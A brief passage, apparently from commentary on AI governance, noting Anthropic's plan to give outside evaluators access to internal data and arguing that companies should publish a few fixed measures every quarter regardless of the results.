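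Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data, which would help if they can publish their findings. Companies would help most in judging the order by committing to choose a few measures now, apply them to both research and other work, and publish the results every quarter, whether or not they rise.
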